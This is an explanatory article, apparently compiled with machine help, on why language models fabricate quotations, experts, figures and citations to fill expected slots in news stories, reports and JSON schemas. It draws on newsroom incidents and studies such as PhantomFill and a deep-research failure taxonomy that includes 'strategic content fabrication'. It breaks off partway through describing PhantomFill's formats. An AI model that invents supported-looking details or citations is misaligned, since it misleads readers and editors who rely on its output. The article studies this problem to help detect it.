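# Genre templates and fabricated detail in model-generated reports

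## What are genre templates and fabricated details?

A genre template is the set of parts, in their usual order, that readers and writers expect in a given kind of text. A news story about a fire has a headline, an opening sentence with the main facts, a count of the injured and usually a remark from a fire officer. A radiologist's report has findings, a conclusion and often a comparison with an earlier scan. Each expected part is a slot, and the content a writer puts there is its filler. Sometimes there is nothing to put in a slot, because the officer made no remark or there is no earlier scan. A careless writer then makes something up instead of leaving the slot out or telling the reader that the information is missing.

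Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many texts of this kind, and they make up some of the details. A fabricated detail is a specific statement that has no support in the source or in any other evidence available to the writer. Researchers usually class such statements as hallucinations, the general term for false or unsupported output from a language model. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that some patients produce without intending to deceive. One possible explanation is that the model follows a genre template, for example by adding a quotation because stories of that kind have quotations.

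### How a news story is built

The linguist Teun van Dijk argued in the 1980s that news stories share a schema, a set of categories that stays the same whatever the event. The headline and the lead (the opening sentence or paragraph) form a summary. The main event and its consequences follow. Background covers the present context and earlier history. Verbal reactions are quotations from officials, witnesses and people affected, and a comment may say what is likely to happen next. A story can omit some of these categories, but the summary comes first.

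Newsroom teaching describes a similar pattern in different terms. The lead answers the five Ws (who, what, when, where and why), and the rest forms an inverted pyramid, with the facts in descending order of importance, so that an editor short of space can cut from the bottom. Textbooks turn this general pattern into a checklist for each type of event. *Fires (News)* (2011), a teaching page that follows Tim Harrower's textbook *Inside Reporting*, lists the victims and their injuries, the type of building, the location, the time and how the fire was discovered. If the building is commercial, the reporter should find out what the firm makes or does there. The story should end with a "kicker", either a surprise twist or a strong quotation, so the template includes a place for a quotation before the reporter has spoken to anyone.

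CCNMTL's *News Simulation*, an online exercise from Columbia University, has students ask the building's owner about insurance and for a damage estimate. McGraw Hill's *Accidents and Disasters*, a journalism workbook, lists property losses as an important part of a disaster story and uses accounts from officers and victims to make the story vivid. It also warns reporters not to give the cause of a fire unless it is in the official record. McGraw Hill's *Chapter Summary* has a checklist for traffic accidents that includes arrests, comments and acts of heroism.

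Reporters use these lists to see what they need to find out. A reporter who is missing a detail can call the fire station, but a program that has only the reporter's notes and can't ask anyone has to leave the detail out or make it up.

### Slots and default fillers

The idea of a slot with a ready-made filler has a history in artificial intelligence. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed that when people meet a new situation, they recall a frame, a structure that represents a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. The top levels of a frame are fixed and hold what is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots for the details that vary, and a slot can require its filler to meet conditions, such as being a person or an object of sufficient value.

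In Minsky's theory, each slot in a frame normally starts with a default assignment, so the frame contains a great many details not "specifically warranted by the situation". Better information easily displaces these defaults.

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed a similar idea for sequences of events. Their *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) introduced the script to account for what people know about everyday situations. Bower (1979) lists a script's parts as standard roles, props, conditions for entering, a sequence of scenes, and the normal results. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* divides the stock example, the restaurant script, into entering, ordering, eating and leaving. It considers a short text in which John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless. On Schank's account, understanding the text means building a representation of the whole script,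 fitting in the stated facts and assuming unstated ones, such as that John sat down.

Such assumptions are useful to a reader. Hardly anybody writes that John sat down, and a reader who could not assume it would follow very little. A wrong assumption does a reader little harm, because the next sentence can correct it. But if a writer puts the same assumption on the page, other readers will take it for something the writer found out.

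Match reports have slots too. StatsMonkey, a program from 2009, wrote baseball stories from game data, and *Generating Reports, Fiction, and Text That Sounds Good* (Montfort, 2025) reprints the start of one. The story opens with the player who led the win, the score, the day and the ballpark, then gives that player's figures, a struggling pitcher and the inning that turned the game into a rout. One sentence credits the relief pitchers with allowing "only no runs", which reads as if the program had filled a number slot with zero.

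Medical writing is at least as regular. A radiology report normally gives the reason for the examination, the technique, a comparison with earlier images, the findings and an impression (the radiologist's conclusion). A doctor's note on a visit gives the complaint, history, examination, assessment and plan, in that order. If a model drafts a radiology report from a single scan, it has nothing to put in the comparison section, and "unchanged since the previous study" would be a fabricated detail that could affect treatment. Some clinical software allows for such gaps. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a system that turns conversations with patients into structured records, where each field holds either a value of the right type or a special symbol for "not filled", which ordinary prose lacks.

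### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, predicting each token from those before it, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of hallucination. The earlier tokens include the prompt, with any note or document the user has supplied. The predictions also depend on training, which adjusted the model's internal numbers to better predict an enormous body of writing. News stories commonly contain quotations, so after two paragraphs of a news story, an opening quotation mark is a likely continuation, whether or not the prompt contains anything a person said.

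In an example from Montfort, Mistral 7B, a small open model, was given the start of a news report with a Washington dateline, in which the White House announced something on Friday morning. The model continued it with a statement of deep sadness over the loss of Cookie Monster, which it attributed to the spokeswoman Sarah Huckabee Sanders. The continuation follows the form of a news report, with a named official, a direct quotation and the phrase "said in a statement". But this was a raw model, with no source to follow and no request for the truth. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further stages of training that the models most people use go through. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the kinds of response that people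 prefer. The example therefore shows how genre can shape a raw model's output, but it is weak evidence of how often a current assistant fabricates details to fit a genre.

Tasks in which a model writes from a source include summarisation, which shortens a document while preserving its information, and data-to-text generation, which turns figures or records into prose. Quakebot, which the *Los Angeles Times* has used since 2012 to report small earthquakes, is a simple example of the second and uses no language model. Its author, Ken Schwencke, compared it to the party game Mad Libs in a radio interview that WFAE (2014) carried. The program takes the magnitude and place from a US Geological Survey email, picks a word such as "shallow" to match the depth, and puts them into a "fill-in-the blanks template". Such a program cannot make up a witness if its template has no blank for one, but it can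 still publish a false report, as LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925* records.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and places them in the prompt, and the model writes from them. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, uses the term more broadly, for any combination of a general model with specified sources. Rettberg studies Google's NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a chatty podcast with two synthetic hosts. To find out how much of a podcast did not come from the document, Rettberg generated 20 podcasts from a PDF of one blank page.

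The template was visible in several of the podcasts. In one, a host read aloud what appears to be an instruction to include a detail or quote that the listener would find memorable. Another had a finished quotation in the same place: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance." Rettberg searched the web and the books in archive.org and found no source for it. A third had only "xx" there, and the hosts went on to discuss "xx" as a recurring motif. None of this can have come from the input, which was a blank page. However, the quotation is weaker evidence about genre than it looks, because the model seems to have been explicitly instructed to include one.

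### Unfaithful, untrue, or both

A text is faithful if it agrees with the writer's source, and factual if it agrees with the world. It can be one without being the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary and the BBC journalist's own both gave the year of the election as 2016. The year was correct but wasn't in the article, so it was factual but unfaithful.

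*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris Games, but it is consistent with the model's training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination.

The "2016" is not necessarily a fabricated detail either, because what a model learned in training can count as evidence outside the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are true, but more than 90% of the additions they found in the summaries were wrong. The summaries all came from models from 2020 or earlier.

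The same paper distinguishes two kinds of unfaithfulness. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when he was still Labour's candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith. Huang and colleagues define the two a little more sharply, by whether the output conflicts with the source or can't be verified from it. An invented detail that fills an empty slot is extrinsic, because the source contains nothing on that point for it to contradict.

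The research literature also uses these words in other senses. Bang and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the input or isn't supported by it. An invented quotation in a summary would then most naturally count as intrinsic. Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier output, or established fact, and they put every unverifiable claim in the category of conflicts with fact. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a benchmark's definition of hallucination directly shapes what it measures. The terms "contradiction of the source" and "unsupported addition" are clumsier but less ambiguous.

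### The fire on Dock Street

Suppose that a reporter gives a language model the following note and asks for a news story.

> A warehouse on Dock Street burned on Tuesday night. Two engines came. Nobody was hurt.

The checklists for fire stories, together with van Dijk's categories, produce roughly these slots:

| Slot | Content in the note |
|---|---|
| Event | A warehouse burned |
| Place | Dock Street |
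| Time | Tuesday night |
| Emergency response | Two engines |
| Casualties | None |
| Owner and use of the building | Empty |
| Discovery of the fire | Empty |
| Cause | Empty |
| Damage and insurance | Empty |
| Quotation | Empty |
| Background | Empty |

The five filled slots are enough for a news brief of a sentence or two. A draft that looks more like a full story might run:

> Fire damaged a Dock Street warehouse on Tuesday night, causing an estimated $400,000 in losses. Two engines responded, and nobody was hurt. "Our crews kept it from reaching the neighbouring buildings," said Fire Chief Daniel Marsh. The cause is under investigation.

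Nothing here contradicts the note. The damage figure is an unsupported claim, and the word "estimated" adds another by implying that somebody made an estimate. The quotation adds several more: that the town has a fire chief of that name, that the chief spoke about the fire, that the chief said these words, and that neighbouring buildings were in danger. An editor would catch all the claims in the quotation by asking where it came from.

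The last sentence makes two claims that the note doesn't support, that somebody has opened an investigation and that it hasn't finished. These are easier to miss because the sentence looks like an admission of ignorance. Perhaps the owner told the crew that night that a heater had fallen over, and nobody saw a need to look further. "The cause is unknown" would also go too far, since the fire service may well know it. The reporter's note just doesn't give a cause, so the writer can leave the cause out or flag the gap to the editor.

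The sentence may well be true, since fire services look into most serious building fires. That makes it a good default in Minsky's sense, typical of the situation but not warranted by this instance. Maynez and colleagues exempt from hallucination anything that a reader can infer from the document, but nobody can infer from a burned warehouse that an inquiry is open on the day the story appears. If one is open, the draft is right by luck. The sentence also appears to follow the workbook rule against printing unofficial causes, but it reports an official proceeding that the writer knows nothing about.

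### Isolating the template

The draft alone does not reveal why the model wrote these things. A fabricated detail is template-driven if the model would not have produced it had the genre or format not called for its slot. Nobody can watch the same draft come out both ways, but an experimenter can compare rates. For a slot *s* that the source leaves empty, the quantity of interest is

Δ(*s*) = P(model invents *s* | genre calls for *s*) − P(model invents *s* | genre does not call for *s*)

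where P is a probability, and both terms use the same source and the same length of text. The hypothesis of template-driven fabrication is that Δ(*s*) is greater than zero. If it is zero, the genre makes no difference to that slot, however often the model invents things.

Suppose a model writes up the Dock Street note 100 times as an 80-word news story and 100 times as an 80-word entry in the fire station's log, a genre without quotations. If 34 of the stories and 4 of the log entries contain an invented quotation, then Δ(quotation) = 0.34 − 0.04 = 0.30.

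Sampling error aside, the template therefore accounts for at least 30 of the 34 quotations, the minimum given by the difference in rates. It could account for all 34 if the drafts that have a quotation in the log version would have had none as news stories. Each slot needs its own calculation, since a model might often invent quotations but rarely give a figure for the damage.

A news story and a log entry also differ in tone, readership and how much colour they allow, and any of these might affect the result. A closer comparison would be between a full news story and a news brief, which by convention has no quotations. An even closer one would keep the task the same and change only the form of the answer. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) did this by asking the same question about the same input, with answers given in free text or in required data fields.

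The comparison also has to exclude other causes of invention, such as misreading. Zhang and colleagues show a summary in which a friend called Hill became Lucas, and Huang and colleagues show one that moved the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region of central Africa to its mountain ranges. These errors garble details that are in the source text. Counting only the slots that the source text leaves empty removes most of them, and using the same source text for both genres should balance out the rest.

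Length is harder to control. A model asked for 400 words about a three-sentence note has to find about 380 of them elsewhere, and it may invent details to fill the space in any genre. Templates with more slots also tend to produce longer texts, so an experiment that lets length vary will mix the effect of the template with the effect of length. The experimenter has to fix the length in the instructions. Trimming the drafts afterwards would not work, because the model would already have written them to fill the longer form.

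A question can also presuppose its answer. Huang and colleagues cite a request for the major environmental impacts of building the Eiffel Tower. The response claimed that construction wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. Zhang and colleagues uploaded passages about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The passages did not mention a temple, but the model named Eihei-ji. Asking "What did the fire chief say?" about the Dock Street note would work the same way, so neither version of the prompt may ask for the missing item. The blank-page podcasts fail this test because their instructions apparently called for a quote. A required field labelled "quotation" is a borderline case because it comes close to asking for one.

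The remaining rival explanation is a general lack of knowledge. A model that fails to recognise the limits of its knowledge may invent things wherever it reaches them, with or without a template. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, describes its unique collections of novels. Every empty slot involves some missing knowledge, so no experiment can remove this factor. But the model lacks the fire chief's words both when it writes the story and when it writes the log entry, so missing knowledge alone would produce about as many quotations in each.

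## Which details do models invent in news work, and do source documents prevent it?

Newspapers, magazines and at least one book publisher have printed details that language models made up. Nobody wrote up the same material in a second genre, so we can't use these cases to calculate Δ, the difference in fabrication rates that would isolate the template's effect. But several of the writers have explained what they gave the model, which helps establish whether the slot was empty. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such incidents in the British trade publication Press Gazette, includes most of the cases below.

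### Invented quotations

In April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative opposition, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign that night. He had not used the word. More than two weeks later, the paper said in a correction that an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, which the reporter had not checked. The paper replaced it with a real remark, in which Poilievre instead proposed that constituents be able to petition to remove a member who changes sides.

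A political story normally quotes the politician, so the case fits the idea of a template. It is harder to tell whether the tool lacked a real quote to fill that slot, because the correction does not mention what the tool had read. If it had the text of a speech, it had real words to quote.

*Editor's Note* (2026), from the technology site Ars Technica, retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had generated. The article attributed them to Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. The reporter, Benj Edwards, had wanted exact passages from a blog post by Shambaugh and tried an experimental tool to extract them. The tool's content restrictions blocked the post, which described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. In a statement that Tobitt reprints, Edwards says that a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in the notes for the article,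 and that nobody compared the notes with the post. A template that calls for a quotation can't explain this error, since the post was full of sentences that Edwards could have quoted.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC and former head of the publisher Mediahuis in Ireland, wrote a newsletter about journalism. The reporter Menno van den Bos went through 53 posts and found that 15 contained quotations that could not be verified. Vandermeersch admitted that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini and then worked from the summaries. He said the quotations should have appeared as paraphrases.

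The Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) disputes this explanation. Its author was one of eight commentators quoted in one of the posts, which discussed the magazine's special issue on the future of journalism. The article reports that the quotations were not in the issue and that van den Bos could not find them anywhere else. The author also looked for any occasion on which the remark about "immersive knowledge" might have been made and found none, so there seems to have been no original to paraphrase.

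This case is closer to an empty slot, because an article about a special issue would usually quote its contributors and the summaries may not have contained any quotations. It is unclear how much the models invented, though. Vandermeersch said some of the wording reflected a personal interpretation, and CJR's count of 15 posts covers quotations that were AI-generated "or otherwise fabricated".

Books have the same problem. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* is about the effect of AI on what people believe. In May 2026, when the book had been on sale for five days, a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of a remark it attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Eventually, 26 quotations in the book failed scrutiny. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, recounts that the manuscript had been through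 five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editing caught some AI errors, such as dead links and false document numbers, but missed some that "read cleanly".

One of the survivors was a quotation attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. Rosenbaum also believes that AI tools "fixed" some genuine quotations while the book was being edited, but does not say how many of the 26 were reworded and how many were invented, which may have added quotations where the text had none. The account is Rosenbaum's own, and Rosenbaum has a reason to blame the software. Still, it suggests why conventional editing is poor at catching this sort of error. An editor can easily notice a dead link, but has little reason to query a fluent quotation from a suitable person in a place where readers expect one.

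### Invented people, books and facts

The clearest newsroom example of an empty slot is a May 2026 article in the Danish newspaper Berlingske about a report by Denmark's official economic advisers on protecting drinking water. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) names three professors quoted in the Berlingske article. Another newspaper, Information, could find no trace of two of them. The third name, Hans Estrup Andersen, belongs to a real researcher, but he works at Aalborg University rather than the Technical University of Denmark and had not spoken to Berlingske.

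Tobitt explains that the journalist used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the article was never included. Asked for experts but given no source, the tool supplied names, titles, universities and remarks. The newspaper later cut the whole seven-paragraph passage.

The template account predicts this, but the request itself also asked for the missing item. The blank-page podcasts have the same weakness, since their instructions apparently asked for a quotation. A stricter test would have been to request an article on drinking water without mentioning experts, then check whether the article included any.

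The same Berlingske article also misquoted the advisers' report. The report said that, despite uncertainty in both estimates, treating the water would have to become very cheap before it made more economic sense than a ban. The printed version left out the uncertainty. The article therefore contained both a detail invented where the source material had none and a distortion of wording that was available.

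Invented experts also appear in stories that have no obvious need for them. In June 2026 Techdirt listed five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. One was quoted in a story about an Alabama family whose son had gone missing in Japan, and another in a piece about a fan's 3D model of a game character. A digital rights group is an odd source for either subject, but news features usually quote an outside expert, so it looks as if these people were added to fit the format. However, nobody outside the site knows how it produces its articles or whether a person asked for these names.

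Models also invent book titles. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a syndicated summer reading list, made by a freelancer with an AI agent, that included books that do not exist. A reading list needs titles, but there are plenty of real ones to choose from, so the template did not force the model to invent any. Poor recall of which titles are real would explain the list as well as the template does.

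The same month, the Danish newspaper Politiken printed a fact box about an author that made false claims about the author's prizes and books. Politiken owned a tool that builds fact boxes from its archive, but somebody had used an open AI tool instead. A fact box is about the most form-like item in a newspaper, and its usual entries include prizes and publications. Running the archive tool on the same author and comparing the two boxes would have tested the value of the archive but not the effect of the template, since both boxes would have used the same one.

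Invented figures are rare in these cases, and so are invented events, apart from the false prizes. This may reflect who complains more than what models get wrong, since a misquoted person can write to the editor, while an invented damage estimate has no author who could object.

### Fraud, and the missing denominator

Much of Tobitt's list concerns people who set out to deceive. *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelancer whose stories included named people Press Gazette could not trace. An impostor using the name of the science journalist Caroline Williams sold an article to *Science*. Eleni Nicolaou, a supposed art therapist linked to a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits, was quoted more than 30 times in outlets such as *Forbes* and *Glamour*.

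In such cases somebody wanted false material in print and may have told a model to make up the people in it. A model that does so is following an instruction, not filling a gap in a source. Two of the quotations used by the impostor at *Science* were not even invented, since they had already appeared in stories by other writers. The frauds show that editors readily accept a fabricated expert or case study where they expect to find one, but they can't show that a model would have added it unasked.

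We can't calculate an error rate even from the honest mistakes, because nobody knows how many articles reporters wrote with the same tools without incident. Some mistakes are also more likely to be found than others. Poilievre's speeches are public, and van den Bos happened to check one newsletter. An invented detail will probably stay in print if it is dull, happens to be true, or concerns someone who never reads the paper.

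Reviews of a single writer's work come closer to measuring an error rate, but two such reviews had very different results. Van den Bos found problems in 28% of the Vandermeersch posts. Berlingske hired an outside consultant to check everything its suspended journalist had written since the start of the year, and the consultant found no further errors caused by breaches of the AI rules. Neither review established how many of the pieces involved a model. Measuring a model's error rate requires choosing the tasks in advance and checking every answer.

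### A reporting task over 300 documents

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools on a task that investigative reporters often have, questioning a large pile of documents. The documents were 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. The study put five questions to each tool, supplying 10, 100 or all 300 of the documents. The questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about the arguments in a particular Supreme Court case, to be answered point by point with specific testimonies and their page numbers.

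Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the documents in its prompt, while NotebookLM and ChatGPT, running GPT-5, used retrieval. Gemini and NotebookLM each answered five questions with document sets of three sizes, giving 15 responses per tool. ChatGPT gave only 10 because it could not take 300 documents. One of the three researchers read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and classified each hallucination.

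Twelve of the 40 responses, or 30%, contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (two of 15 responses) for NotebookLM. Faulty responses averaged four errors each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The researchers classed five errors as "alarming", or 14% of the total, which implies about 36 errors altogether.

Very few of these were the kind a slot account predicts. The paper reports no invented entities and no misstated numbers. It mentions one wrongly expanded acronym and "several" fabricated quotations, without an exact count. The researchers put nearly all the other cases in the classification's "miscellaneous" category and describe them as overconfident interpretation of two main types.

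In one type of error, the model added an unsupported description of a document, for example that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a court filing was meant for lawyers. In the other, it dropped an attribution. It turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and it presented worries that a news story had attributed to a source as its own assertions.

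The lost attributions are hard to explain with a simple slot account, in which models mainly work by completing a template. News and research writing both have a slot for the name of whoever made a claim, yet the model left out the senator's name when it could have copied it from the source.

It is less clear whether a template explains the descriptions of audience. A summary of a document may have a slot for its intended readers, which the model filled. But if a new slot can be added to explain every unsupported remark, no output could prove the theory wrong. The slots have to be listed before anyone looks at the output, as they are in the checklist for fire stories, and few lists for a question about TikTok would include a description of the intended audience.

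Hagar and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they conclude that models "don't invent facts", because a made-up quotation is a made-up fact about what somebody said. One of the alarming errors also looks like a filled template slot. ChatGPT presented the possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which answers "Why?", one of the five Ws, with a reason that was not in the document it cited. So templates may explain some of the errors in the study, but only a minority.

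It does not isolate the effect of the template even for those, because all five prompts asked for an answer to a question, with no second genre to compare and no fixed length. The narrowest prompt also asked for testimonies from a Supreme Court ruling, though in such a case the court reviews the record of earlier proceedings and does not hear witnesses.

The researchers credit NotebookLM's low rate to the citations it attaches to its answers. That may be right, but the three tools differ in their models as well as in how they handle documents. The numbers are also small. If all the tools were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as 2 in 15 against 10 in 25 would occur about 15% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples. The researchers call their findings directional.

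The same product, NotebookLM, made up a quotation in Rettberg's podcast, which it generated from a blank page. The TikTok task used a different format and also supplied up to 300 documents, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the documents and how much from the podcast format, which favors a memorable line.

### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a far larger study, examined what ordinary users get when they ask about the news. It involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 30 common questions in May and June 2025, and journalists rated 2,709 responses. It remains the main evidence of its kind. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect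 public service media* (2026) still cited its figures in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of the news they generate.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of responses. Significant accuracy problems, which include errors in both facts and the wording of direct quotations, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's own earlier round to 37%.

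The "sourcing" category included both claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source at all. Only the first of these could be a fabricated detail. One of Gemini's answers to Radio France, about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, had both sourcing and quotation errors. Gemini named a satirical Radio France segment as its source, but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. It also misquoted the segment, changing the tense and adding "non, non" at the end.

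The altered quotation is a copying error, since the real words were in Radio France's transcript. The link works but leads to the wrong thing, and it looks like filler, added because the answer format has a place for a link after each claim. But the broadcasters had also begun every question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible, so the prompt called for a source as well. The audit didn't test the questions without that request, so it doesn't show how many of the bad citations would have disappeared without it.

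Two of the 30 questions make a more useful comparison, although the broadcasters did not design it. They were how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake and how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Both call for a single number, so the slot to fill is the same. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers about the earthquake and 9% of those about the World Cup.

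The need for a number can't by itself explain a fivefold difference. The available content also differs. The number of host countries was settled years ago, while an earthquake's death toll changes daily, so reports of different ages give different totals. This is compatible with the template account, which concerns slots that the source leaves empty. It is also a reason not to blame the format for errors that arise only when the evidence is poor. The comparison is rough because the ratings include missing context, and a death toll needs more explanation than a count of hosts.

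The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full set, which included some that individual broadcasters had added. That is 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. The figure covers only refusals of a whole question, so it leaves out cases where an assistant abstains on one point, for example by writing that reports of the death toll differ. Still, a system that answers 99.5% of questions about current events will have answered some for which it had no adequate source.

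### How retrieval leaves a slot empty

The tools that made these errors could search or had been given documents. Source documents can't rule out invented details, because search only ranks passages by how well they match the request. A simple retrieval system doesn't check whether the top passages contain the information the model will need before it starts writing.

Suppose the reporter with the note about the Dock Street fire uses such a system to get more material. The search may find nothing relevant, perhaps because the fire was last night and nobody else has written about it. Most search systems rank whatever they have, so in that case they often return five passages about other fires. The Berlingske case was simpler because the one document that mattered was never attached.

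More likely, the documents cover the topic but lack the detail. The search returns a planning application for the warehouse, a council report on the street and a story about a previous fire next door. These rank highly because they share the request's subject matter, but none quotes the fire chief about last night. The prompt is now much longer and full of true facts about Dock Street, but it still lacks a quotation for the story.

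It may even be more dangerous, because the story about the earlier fire could quote a fire chief by name, and the model could attach that name to a new remark or move the old remark to the new fire. An editor who looked up the name would find a real person. The tool made this sort of error when it gave the real Hans Estrup Andersen the wrong university and an interview that never took place, although nobody has established where it got his name.

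The documents may also conflict. If one report puts the loss at $200,000 and another at $500,000, a careful writer would give both figures and say who made each estimate. A model that prints only one is being selective, but its figure does have a source. If it prints the midpoint, $350,000, it has fabricated a detail, because nobody made that estimate. Reporting both estimates is harder when a data field accepts only one number.

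Joren and colleagues (2025) studied the second of these situations in *Sufficient Context*. They called a set of retrieved passages sufficient if it contained enough information for a definite answer to the question, whether or not it was on the right topic. They used a language model to sort questions from existing test sets by this standard, then compared the answers several models gave when the passages were sufficient and when they were not.

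The larger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, they often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Smaller models made mistakes or abstained even when the passages were sufficient. Gemma, a small open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Joren and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the model more confident and so less likely to abstain.

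If that is right, adding documents can make invention more likely when the documents lack the needed detail. These are older models, and the size of the effect may be different in current ones. A wrong answer can also come from misreading a passage or recalling an outdated fact, rather than from inventing a detail.

The experiment provides incomplete evidence about templates. A question always calls for an answer, so every condition included a slot and only the evidence varied. The definition of Δ requires holding the evidence fixed and varying whether the slot is present. Joren and colleagues show that an empty slot is risky, but they leave open whether a model would have volunteered the same false detail if nothing in the task had called for it.

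### Reports by deep-research agents

A deep-research agent runs many searches in succession and then writes a long report with citations. The report follows a strong template, with a summary, a review of the evidence, figures, a comparison of options and a list of references. It has many more slots than a news story, and the agent has to fill them from whatever its searches found.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) examined about 1,000 of these reports and classified their failures in the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy (DEFT), which has 14 categories grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation. One generation failure is "strategic content fabrication", in which the agent produces professional-looking but unsupported material so that the report appears rigorous. This accounted for nearly a fifth of all the failures.

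That is a share of the failures, not of the reports, so it doesn't mean that one report in five contains a fabrication. It contrasts with the TikTok study, where most of the problems came from interpretation rather than invented material. The tasks may explain the difference. A question about supplied documents can have a short answer, while a research report is expected to include data and references whether or not the agent found any.

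The evidence can't establish that the fabrication was "strategic". People and language models classified the failures by reading finished reports, which don't show whether the agent was trying to appear rigorous or only continuing in the style of reports that contain figures. The template account requires only imitation of that style. Either way, the fabrications fit the account well, because they are the kind of detail readers expect in a professional report.

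But every agent in the study wrote a report, and the task checklists included requirements for its structure. No agent answered the same question in a format without a place for data or references. The length of the reports may also have contributed to the fabrication. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to keep the search results and word count the same, and ask for the report once with a statistics section and once without.

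## Does an empty slot by itself make a model invent?

PhantomFill, the July 2026 test by Usman, compares formats, which the news cases and the deep-research reports do not. Thirteen models answered the same question in several formats. Most of these were data records for other programs to read, which work differently from a news story.

### Records with required fields

A program can't easily use an answer written in prose. Developers therefore often ask a model for JSON, a plain-text format that stores information in labelled fields. In JSON, the Dock Street note might look like this:

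> {"street": "Dock Street", "engines": 2, "injured": 0, "cause": null}

The value null marks a field with no content. A separate specification, the JSON schema, lists the fields, the type of value each accepts and which are required. Some fields are enums, which accept only values from a fixed list. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools*, a weather program requires a location and has an optional enum for the unit, which can be Celsius or Fahrenheit.

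A developer can put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it, but the model may still reply in prose. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would break the schema before the model chooses the next one (*The Constraint Tax*, 2026). If an enum for a customer's mood allows only "satisfied" and "frustrated", the model has to write one of those words, even if the customer never said anything.

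OpenAI's first JSON feature ensured valid JSON but not any particular set of fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a feature that would also make the output match the developer's own schema. Developers must mark every field as required, but OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Structured Outputs*, explains how to allow null for a field that may be empty. The guide also warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it, but doesn't say how often this happens.

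### What PhantomFill tested

PhantomFill's main inputs are 40 made-up social media posts on subjects such as health, finance and parenting. Each post shows engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The model must describe how people are reacting. Usman calls these inputs unanswerable by construction and counts any concrete answer as a fabrication. A control version of each post includes three replies that agree with one another, which would reveal whether a model always says it can't tell.

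Each model answered in three formats:

- In prose, it wrote two to four sentences and could simply say that it had no replies to go on.
- In JSON with an escape value, it could enter "insufficient_evidence" in an enum, or null in a text or list field.
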